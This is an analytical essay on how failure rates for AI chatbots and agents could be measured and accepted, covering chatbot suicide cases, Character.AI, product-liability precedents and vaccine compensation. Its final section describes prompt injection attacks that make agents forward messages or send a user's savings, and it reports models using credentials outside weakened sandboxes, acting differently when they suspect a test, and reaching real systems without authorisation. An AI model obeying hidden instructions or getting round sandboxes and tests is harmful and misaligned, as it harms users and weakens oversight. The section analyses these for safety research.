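Models scored 74.2% in single exchanges and 68.5% in conversations with several turns. This fits OpenAI's acknowledgement, although nearly all the longer conversations had just three messages from the user. In a separate exercise, testers tried to make one Google model fail in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and 18 contained at least one violation. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, this result, like OpenAI's 9%, is not a failure rate for ordinary use. In the main test, the clinicians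 had written the users' messages in advance, so it could not show how a real person would react to a better or worse reply.

### The evidence of benefit

A regulator can accept a drug's residual risk because trials have measured its benefit. There is little evidence that general chatbots benefit people in distress. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review in *npj Digital Medicine* that examined 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. The reviewers considered it unclear how often chatbots make false statements, show bias or agree excessively with users, and how these behaviors affect users. SmarterArticles also finds little research on what chatbots do well. An often-quoted figure, which it traces to an April 2026 preprint, is that only 16% of chatbot interventions have been rigorously tested for efficacy.

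There are good reasons to think that some users benefit. A chatbot is available at night and costs little or nothing, and users may tell it things they tell nobody else. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who shared her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT but not with her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The chatbot had an opportunity to help that no person had, but confiding in it did not lead her to someone who could intervene before she died.

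ChatGPT would save far more lives than plaintiffs allege it has taken if it persuaded even 1 in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people a week to call someone who prevents their death, but nobody has shown that it does. The tests by Transluce and by Rein and colleagues measure whether models write what clinicians recommend. Their results are encouraging but don't establish that fewer people die.

### Data that would settle the question

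The absolute failure rate is the easiest missing figure to supply. OpenAI could draw a random sample of real conversations with signs of suicidal intent, have clinicians grade them under strict privacy rules, and publish the results by user age and conversation length. If 30 of 10,000 conversations contained a serious failure, the rate would be 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 0.4%. The sample should also include conversations that the detection system did not flag, because otherwise the rate would leave out people whose distress the system missed.

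OpenAI employs people to read disturbing conversations, but the team is tiny and cannot keep up with the volume, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Reviewing every conversation would take far more work than grading a sample. It is also hard to tell who is in immediate danger. About 1.2 million people show explicit signs of suicide risk in ChatGPT each week. In a population of 800 million, roughly 1,300 people die by suicide each week, and even if all of them had shown such signs in ChatGPT that week, they would be only about 1 in 900 of the people who did.

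Researchers still could not tell from failure rates how many deaths the chatbot causes or prevents. They would need to link records of use to death registries. Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people in despair may turn to a chatbot more often. Researchers could avoid this problem by introducing each new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of users first and comparing the two groups.

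Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose 1.2 million people who had shown signs of suicidal intent took part, half of them with the new safeguard, and 1 in 1,000 would otherwise die within a year. If the safeguard prevented a fifth of deaths, about 480 people would die in the group that had it and about 600 in the group that didn't. The trial would very probably detect that difference, since an 80% chance of doing so requires only about 630 deaths in total. For the same chance of detecting a reduction of a tenth, the total would have to be about 2,800, more than twice as many deaths as would occur in this trial. Hospital visits after self-harm are more common than deaths, so a trial that counted them could produce a result sooner.

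It would be wrong to withhold a safeguard already known to save lives. But a company that releases updates in stages could, with little extra effort, randomise which users get a new safeguard first, as long as everyone received it soon and the trial stopped early if one group did clearly worse. Linking medical records would need consent or a legal basis and would be impossible in many countries, so the results might apply only to places with good registries.

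None of these studies could determine whether ChatGPT contributed to a particular death. Determining this requires the complete conversations, the model version that produced them, a log of which safeguards operated, and evidence about the rest of the person's life. In Adam Raine's case, the court has the full transcripts.

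## Pressure to act after chatbot deaths

Nobody has measured how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent, but companies, legislators and juries have acted on individual deaths. In November 2025 Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with them. It did so 13 months after the first lawsuit over a user's death, without publishing any estimate of the risk.

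### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022. Users create a character, or pick one of the millions that others have made, and a language model writes its replies. Teenagers could join at 13.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his breakdown and death, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*.

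How much the company knew about the danger is disputed. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the founders had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google kept from the public because of unresolved safety concerns. It quotes Shazeer saying in 2023 that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup can move faster. His remarks suggest he knew of a general danger, but not that he had considered suicide in particular.

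The company knew that it had many young users. According to a court filing by a group of states, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), its records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, and users had given an age under 18 on more than 2.1 million of them, about one in ten. The true share was probably higher, because until late 2025 the company relied on the birthdate users typed in.

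Character.AI first added safeguards and kept the chats open. On 23 October 2024, a day after Garcia sued, it offered the family condolences and pointed to new measures, including a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line when the software detects words about suicide or self-harm (TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*). In December it announced a separate model for teenagers, designed to steer away from sensitive and suggestive content (Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024)). Later it limited romantic conversations and gave parents some information about their children's use.

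Some of the safeguards worked badly. Shortly after Garcia sued, reporters at Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide, some of which claimed expertise in preventing it. Harrison Dupré writes that one discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line.

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then their chat time would be limited, starting at two hours a day and falling as the date approached. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company also introduced age checks, with facial recognition and identity documents as a last resort.

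The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", K-12 Dive reported. If such chat can harm teenagers even when every reply is acceptable, even a perfect filter would not make it safe. But the company did not say what had convinced it. Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned none of the lawsuits and cited no internal safety research.

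The company may also have lost fewer users to the restriction than it would have a year earlier. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that earlier safeguards had already driven away much of the under-18 user base, according to Business Ghana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

### Evidence on the effect

No study appears to have measured whether teenagers became safer. The restriction's effect is also hard to study because it applied to all under-18s within a few weeks, including those in Australia, according to the online safety regulator eSafety. That left no obvious comparison group.

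Counting deaths would not help much either in judging whether a restriction worked. If 7 in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, which is in the range of recent US figures, a group of 2.1 million would have about 147 deaths a year. A restriction that prevented a tenth of them would save about 15 lives a year. That is less than the difference of about 17 that chance typically produces between two annual totals of this size.

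Some teenagers probably still have access despite the restriction. Kentucky's Attorney General alleges that children can get around it by entering a false birthdate, and that the Stories feature, which remains open to minors, can depict explicit relationships and violence. According to Bot Mutiny, the states also point out that the company adopted the restriction voluntarily, so a new owner could reverse it.

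Others may have moved to a different chatbot. If *a* is the risk that Character.AI adds for a teenager, *b* the risk that another chatbot adds, *s* the share of teenagers who switch to one and *w* the average harm from losing the chats, the restriction reduces the average risk by

a − s × b − w

If 80% of teenagers switch to an equally risky chatbot and losing access to the first harms nobody, the restriction removes only a fifth of the added risk. If the other chatbot is a third as risky, the restriction removes almost three-quarters.

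Another chatbot may not be much safer. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers an "unacceptable risk" after tests with more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, testers received no alert after explicitly discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating.

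A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that losing access to the chatbot characters might itself put some teenagers at risk of self-harm or suicide, and asked the state to alert the public (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). The company said it had consulted experts in teenage safety, gradually shortened the permitted hours and given users lists of mental health resources. These were sensible risk controls, but it is unknown whether anyone came to harm during those weeks.

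The company's later bankruptcy reveals little about the restriction, because the company would have lost money even if it had kept all its teenage users. It filed in October 2026 and blamed high costs as well as its legal and regulatory troubles. In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to court documents cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

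The bankruptcy could, however, affect what researchers can learn. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of users' chats, which included conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The winning bidder will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and a court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. Keeping those chats from a buyer protects the children's privacy, but if the company deletes them, the best evidence of what its characters told minors will be lost.

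### GPT-4o, new laws and more lawsuits

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Raine family's lawsuit, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT*, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be about 800,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million users. OpenAI had tried to replace the model in August 2025 but restored it for paying customers within days, after many complained. It is unclear from the complaints whether users were attached to GPT-4o because it helped them or because they had come to depend on it.

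State legislatures have required crisis safeguards. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have and publish a similar protocol. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

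From July 2027 California will also collect an annual count of crisis referrals from each company. The law does not require companies to report how many conversations needed a referral, so the count will not give a failure rate. A company that reports 50,000 referrals might have missed 500 people in crisis or 50,000. Legislators could fix this by also requiring an audit of a random sample of conversations.

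State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that age verification and blanket bans often fail to protect children and can cut them off from useful tools. Ambrose favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead.

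Lawsuits continued alongside the legislation. Character.AI settled several cases over self-harm and suicide early in 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Settlements can help families, but they don't decide whether a chatbot caused the harm. Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January, and in May Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor.

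### Acting without an accepted rate

The Character.AI restriction was arguably justified whatever the true death rate. The company had not published an estimate of how often its characters might contribute to a suicide, and no regulator had judged such a risk tolerable. Sewell Setzer's death therefore could not count as an expected harm, even if it was the only one of its kind among millions of users.

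His age strengthens this argument. Parents can accept a drug's risks for a child after a doctor explains them, as the parents of boys who received Elevidys did. But children could open a Character.AI account on their own, and many parents did not know what the service was. The company also could not call teenagers unintended users, since it let them join from the age of 13.

The service also lacked inexpensive safeguards. The company publicised its crisis pop-up two years after the service opened. Removing characters devoted to suicide would have cost little, and the company could have done it without estimating how many people they harmed. Under ALARP, the company should have taken both measures before launch.

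These points make a strong case for action but only a moderate one for the action the company took. A missing pop-up is a reason to add one, but ending open-ended chat for more than two million accounts is a much larger step. It is justified only if the chats would remain too dangerous with better safeguards, and the company had no published evidence for or against that. Since the company was selling entertainment to children, it was reasonable to put the burden of proof on it.

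The restriction is easiest to defend as a pause for the company to gather evidence. The company could have reopened supervised chats to a randomly chosen group of older teenagers, with their parents' consent, and compared the teenagers' wellbeing with that of a group without access. Without such a study, nobody will know whether the restriction should be permanent.

### The pull of a named victim

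Another explanation is that people reacted more strongly to the death of a named boy with a grieving mother than the overall risk deserved. The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the sense of duty to save identifiable people from avoidable death even when the money could do more good elsewhere.

Oregon encountered this pressure in 1990, when it ranked medical treatments for its public insurance programme partly by cost-effectiveness. According to David Hadorn's *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991), the draft list put capping a tooth above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill, because capping was so much cheaper that the same budget could treat far more people. Oregon abandoned the draft. Hadorn argued that no ranking can survive if it ignores the wish to save a person in immediate danger.

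The rule of rescue fits the Character.AI case imperfectly, because Sewell Setzer had already died and the restriction could only protect unidentified future users. If his death moved people to act, it did so by making a general danger vivid.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested whether a named victim has this effect in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007). They paid students $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity. Some students read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, others read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa, and a third group read both.

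| What the students read | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Rokia's story | $2.38 |
| Statistics | $1.14 |
| Both | $1.43 |

The students gave about twice as much to Rokia as to the unnamed millions, and gave less to her when they also saw the statistics. This is the best-known evidence for the "identifiable victim effect", but it has held up poorly. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated two of the paper's experiments with 1,004 people online and found essentially no effect. The replication asked about imaginary donations, so it does not strictly refute a result obtained with real money. However, an earlier review of the literature by Lee and Feeley (2016) found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means that identifiability accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people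 help.

The psychology is therefore a weak basis for dismissing the reaction to chatbot deaths as a bias. Named victims were prominent partly because a wrongful-death lawsuit requires a victim and a relative, so when the public learns of a risk through such a lawsuit, it also learns the victim's name. The lawsuit can also reveal chat logs and internal documents that would otherwise stay hidden. Learning from a named case is reasonable if the case contains new evidence.

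The worry about people who lose a benefit does not depend on the psychology. Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024). Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked specifically about suicide, that Replika had stopped them from thinking about killing themselves. The students surveyed were adults who had chosen to use Replika, and there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Still, a person who is alive because of a chatbot has no reason to sue, so legislators are much less likely to hear from the people a restriction would harm.

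If even a fraction of those 30 people were right, the benefit could be large. But the restriction went too far only if the chats prevented more harm among teenagers than they caused, and nobody has shown that they did. Even that would not excuse the missing safeguards, because a crisis pop-up takes nothing away from users who benefit from the chats.

### When a jury sees the risk analysis

A company that wants an accepted failure rate has to put the risk in writing, which its lawyers may advise against. The economist W. Kip Viscusi examined the danger of doing so in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He presented about 500 jury-eligible adults with the case of a car maker whose faulty electrical design caused fires that killed four people a year. Fixing the design would have cost $16 million a year, or $4 million per life saved.

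In some versions of the story, the company had done no analysis. In others, it had compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives at stake and concluded that the change was not worthwhile. The mock jurors tended to punish the company more heavily if it had done the analysis. They also tended to award more when the company had valued each life at $3 million, a government figure, than when it had used $800,000, the amount courts had awarded to each family. Viscusi attributes this to jurors taking the value in the analysis as a starting point and setting a penalty above it.

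The experiment measured how individuals reacted to a short written story, without witnesses or discussion between jurors. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on mock-jury research that included work by Viscusi, because the oil company Exxon had paid for part of it. The result is plausible, but it does not show how much a real company would lose. The car maker in Viscusi's story had also decided against a repair, and jurors might react quite differently to a company that analysed a risk and then reduced it.

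The case that people usually cite in this debate is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. Ford had estimated the value of a fuel-system change that would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles:

180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 = $49.5 million

The change would have cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. When a magazine published this calculation in 1977, readers took it as proof that Ford had let Pinto drivers burn to save money.

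Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that much of this was wrong. Ford had prepared the document for the federal safety regulator and had taken the $200,000 value from the regulator. The analysis covered fires after rollovers in all American cars and light trucks. The jury in the most famous Pinto case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, never saw the document.

That case arose from a 1972 crash in which a car hit a stalled Pinto from behind. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The jury heard that Ford's own crash tests had shown that the tank was weak and that improvements would have cost between a few dollars and about $15 per car. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981 and criticised Ford for "balancing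 human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

Ford was therefore punished for leaving out a cheap safeguard against a danger it knew about, as its written records proved. Schwartz found that the Pinto's share of fatal crashes with fire roughly matched its share of cars on the road, although it did worse in rear-end collisions. But as with Cruise's software, a tolerable overall rate did not excuse a known fault that was cheap to fix.

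A 2019 Tesla crash is a test of whether warning users protects the maker. A Model S using the driver-assistance system Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for his phone. Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel, and this driver admitted he was at fault.

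In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million. It also added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla oversold the system and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the award may still change.

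Tesla's warning helped its case, and the jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver. But the warning could not fully excuse Tesla, because drivers using driver-assistance systems predictably lose attention, just as the pilots of the 737 MAX predictably struggled with an unfamiliar emergency. American product law generally expects a maker to adopt a reasonable safer design even if it has warned of the danger. The warning was also addressed to the driver, and the people who were hit had not accepted the risk.

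A documented warning helps a maker most against complaints that nobody told the user about a risk, and much less against complaints about the design, because it proves that the maker knew of the risk. OpenAI's statement that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations could help it against later claims that it hid the problem, but could also help a family that argues the company should have limited long conversations about suicide.

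This gives companies a reason to keep their estimates vague, which would be bad for safety. Chatbot laws could require every company to report measured failure rates and could state, as drug regulation does, that a report is not an admission that the product caused harm. A company that measures carefully would then be no worse off than one that avoids measuring. Courts should still be able to hear evidence that a company knew of a cheap remedy and did not use it.

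### Paying for a listed harm

Society can also respond to a severe harm without withdrawing the product or proving that anyone did wrong. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has done this since 1988. Congress created it after lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market and threatened the supply of childhood vaccines.

The programme works as follows:

1. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella costs them $2.25. The money goes into a trust fund.
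2. The government publishes a table of injuries for each vaccine, with the period in which each must begin. For tetanus vaccines, one entry is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours.
3. An injured person, or a parent, files a claim against the government in a federal court. If the injury and its timing match the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause.
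4. People whose injury is not in the table can still claim, but they have to prove that the vaccine caused it.
5. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death it pays $250,000. It normally covers lawyers' fees too, even for a reasonable claim that fails.

Claimants must go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. They may still sue if they reject the programme's decision, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. The government has compensated roughly one person for every million doses distributed since 2006. Many of these payments were settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine was the cause.

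A payment from the fund does not undermine the vaccine's safety argument, because the argument already accounted for the injury. Vaccines against rotavirus, a stomach infection, show the difference between a listed harm and an unacceptable one. The first American vaccine, RotaShield, caused intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in about 1 in 10,000 infants, and its maker withdrew it in 1999. The vaccines now in use cause the same injury in between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants, and they remain on the market with the injury listed in the table.

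The main obstacle to copying this for chatbots is the presumption of cause. If a group exposed to a product suffers a harm R times as often as a similar group without it, the share of the exposed group's cases that the product caused is roughly

(R − 1) / R

R is the risk of a harm after an exposure divided by the risk without it. The exposure causes more than half of the cases that follow it only when R is greater than 2. Anaphylaxis is so rare in any given four hours that R is very large for the four hours after a vaccination, and the vaccine causes nearly every case in that period. Nobody knows R for suicide after a conversation with a chatbot.

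Roughly 70,000 suicides a year are expected among 800 million users. If a tenth of them, 7,000, occurred within a week of a worrying conversation, a fund that paid $250,000 for each would pay out $1.75 billion a year, or about $2.20 per user, which is affordable. But if chatbots had caused 500 of those 7,000 deaths, 93% of the money would go to families whose loss had another cause. The official list of deaths would also imply to the public that chatbots had probably caused all 7,000.

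A fund could instead examine the transcript and pay if the chatbot had encouraged suicide or failed to offer help. This would be fairer, though clinicians who graded such replies for OpenAI disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. The fund would also no longer be compensating people for the unavoidable effects of a product that works as designed, such as anaphylaxis after a perfectly made vaccine, because a chatbot that encourages suicide has failed to do what its maker intended.

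Vaccines have other advantages over chatbots. Regulators approve each one after trials that measure its benefit, and doctors record the date and batch of each dose. A chatbot's behaviour can change with an update, and the only record of a conversation may be held by the company or stored on a locked phone. Governments also urge parents to vaccinate, partly to protect other people's children, which gives the public a strong reason to support the few who are injured, whereas nobody has a comparable duty to use a chatbot.

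A fixed charge per user would also do little to make chatbots safer, because a careless company would pay the same as a careful one. A charge that rose with each company's failure rate would keep companies under pressure to improve, but the fund would first need that rate to be measured independently in real conversations.

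## AI agents and frontier models with measured failure rates

Developers of AI agents publish failure rates of a kind that is mostly missing for chatbots. An agent is a program in which a language model acts for its user, for example by answering email, writing code or paying bills. When Anthropic releases a new Claude model, it publishes a system card, a safety report with test results. Most of the percentages in it only measure errors in a test. They resemble accepted failure rates, but nobody entitled to judge the resulting harm has accepted them.

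### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page, message or file, and an agent that reads it follows it as if it came from the user. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward a month of private messages to a stranger.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports several tests of the model's resistance to attacks. In the broadest one, the security firm Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing those that tended to work on many models. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For most other developers' models, the success rate after 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%.

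Other tests gave very different results for the same model. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards are filters that scan for planted instructions and, in the browser test, block dangerous actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
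| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The 57% comes from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios. Anthropic calls this a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to have that advantage. Without the safeguards, every successful attack in the coding tests was against an older model that answers some requests in Fable's place.

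The 0% comes from only 110 scenarios, so the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.7% (the 95% upper limit). The attacks in that test were first developed against an older Claude model, and someone who had practised against Fable and its safeguards might have done better.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was its "most robust model to date" on Gray Swan's test and at least as good as its predecessor on the other tests. These conclusions only compare Fable 5.1 with other models, and Anthropic does not give a success rate at which it would have delayed the release.

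Measured failure rates also change when the test changes. In August 2026 The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. In September Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results. If a regulator had set a limit of 3%, Opus 5 would have met it in August and exceeded it in September without any change to the model.

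### Models that overstep their permissions

An agent can also do something its user or developer has forbidden even when no attacker is involved. Developers often confine a model to a sandbox, a closed environment with only the files and access it needs. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

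The 3.1% tells us how often the model takes an opening that testers have left for it. The rate of serious harm in use depends on two other numbers as well:

r = a × b × c

Here r is the share of tasks that end in serious harm, a is the share that give the model such an opening, b is how often it takes the opening, and c is how often serious harm follows. A test result of 3.1% for b is compatible with very different values of r. If the model has an opening in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and 1 in 1,000 of the openings it takes causes serious harm, r is about 1 in 32 million. If it has an opening in 1 of 10 tasks, and 1 in 100 of the openings it takes causes serious harm, r is about 1 in 32,000.

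Even b may differ in real use. Mythos 5.2's output included suspicions that it was in a test more often than the output of other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Figures from real use avoid some of these problems, but a rate per response can make failures look rarer than a rate per task would. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual responses). When it did, it was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. A long task can take hundreds of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of at least one violation, which is not far from the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

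The choice of exposure can change a rate far more than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have gone online, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four cases in 481 million is a rate of about 1 in 120 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they are weak evidence of what a model does when it can reach a real system.

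### Attackers who choose and repeat

The Poisson check doesn't work when someone is trying to cause the harm, because the failures are then not independent and do not occur at a steady rate.

VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed 86% of the time within ten attempts and almost always within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, apparently because every attack failed in some scenarios, while early attempts succeeded in others.

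Fable 5.1's failures were also concentrated in certain scenarios. With safeguards on, the first coding attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts overall. If the risk had been equal across all 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each would have produced at least one success in about 39 of them. The attacker succeeded in only 18, where about 4.6% of attempts worked. The overall rate therefore overstates the risk for a user whose tasks resemble the other 22 scenarios, and greatly understates it when an attacker can target the 18 weak ones.

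A successful attack can also be copied. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Suppose 1,000 people each receive a malicious message, with an average success chance of 1 in 1,000. If every message is different and the outcomes are independent, one person is expected to be harmed, and the chance of ten or more being harmed is about 1 in 9 million. If everyone receives the same message, and it works on all their agents or none, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 people are harmed. The average number harmed is the same in both cases, but a limit that assumes independent failures would be useless in the second.

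In practice it is worse, because attackers reuse the messages that work rather than sending messages at random. Anthropic reasonably replies that real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both should lower the rate of harm in use, but neither makes the failures independent.

### A customer who loses her savings

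Suppose a retired teacher lets an AI agent read her email and pay her bills. An email contains a hidden instruction, and the agent obeys it by sending all her savings, $40,000, to a stranger. The company that makes the agent had published a test in which the agent obeyed hidden instructions 0.1% of the time, and the test included instructions to make unwanted payments.

The kind of harm was therefore documented, at least in outline, but its severity was not, because the test counted a $5 payment and the loss of someone's savings as the same failure. The cause also matches the documented one, unless the agent's log shows that a safeguard was switched off or a different model answered.

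To judge whether its losses fit the published 0.1% success rate for attacks, the company needs to know how many attacks its agents face, and it probably doesn't. If its agents handle 20 million payments a year and 1 in 10,000 involves an attack, there are 2,000 attacks, and two should succeed. If 1 in 100 involves an attack, 200 should succeed. The company knows how many payments its agents make but may not notice most failed attacks, so it may be unable to tell whether even a hundred losses exceed the published rate.

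The safety argument also had to cover the teacher, since the company invited ordinary customers to connect their bank accounts. But nobody entitled to accept the risk had done so. The company's managers approved the release, no financial regulator had judged the failure rate tolerable, and the teacher had never seen it. Publishing the rate in a long technical report is not comparable to having customers sign a form acknowledging the risk, as natalizumab patients do.

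Her loss is therefore not an expected harm, even though the company had measured and disclosed the failure. The company should also have to explain why it let an agent empty an account without asking the owner. A confirmation step or a day's delay for unusually large payments would take little effort, so under ALARP the lack of such a safeguard is reason enough to reopen the argument, whatever the failure rate.

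The company could show confidence in its estimate by promising to refund customers' losses. Refunding two $40,000 losses a year would cost it less than half a cent per payment, but refunding 200 would cost 40 cents per payment. Refunds wouldn't make the agent safer, but the company, rather than its customers, would pay if the estimate was too low.

### Acceptable risk under the Code of Practice

Nobody can estimate the frequency of a catastrophe from past cases in this way. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;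 loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code does not say how much of any of these risks is acceptable. Instead it asks each developer to take these steps:

1. Define measurable risk tiers for each of the four risks, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model has reached. Developers may add estimates of probability but don't have to.
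2. Explain how the tiers determine whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that method.
3. Leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the tests and the safeguards.
4. Continue developing or selling the model only if the risks are acceptable by these criteria.

A tier is a level of capability, not an accepted failure rate. A model that reaches one may need stronger safeguards, but the tier is not an estimate of how many deaths to expect.

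Classifying a model under Anthropic's tiers for harmful manipulation still requires considerable judgement. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also win people's trust and change their beliefs over time. In Anthropic's tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 with less training to refuse harmful requests scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two simulated campaigns, which was within the Tier 2 range. Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum the test could measure and the targets were simulated people.

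That reasoning is sound but incomplete. The fully trained model did refuse the tasks, but a safety margin should cover the uncertainty that arises when a test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. A cautious developer would assume the model had reached the tier until a better test showed otherwise.

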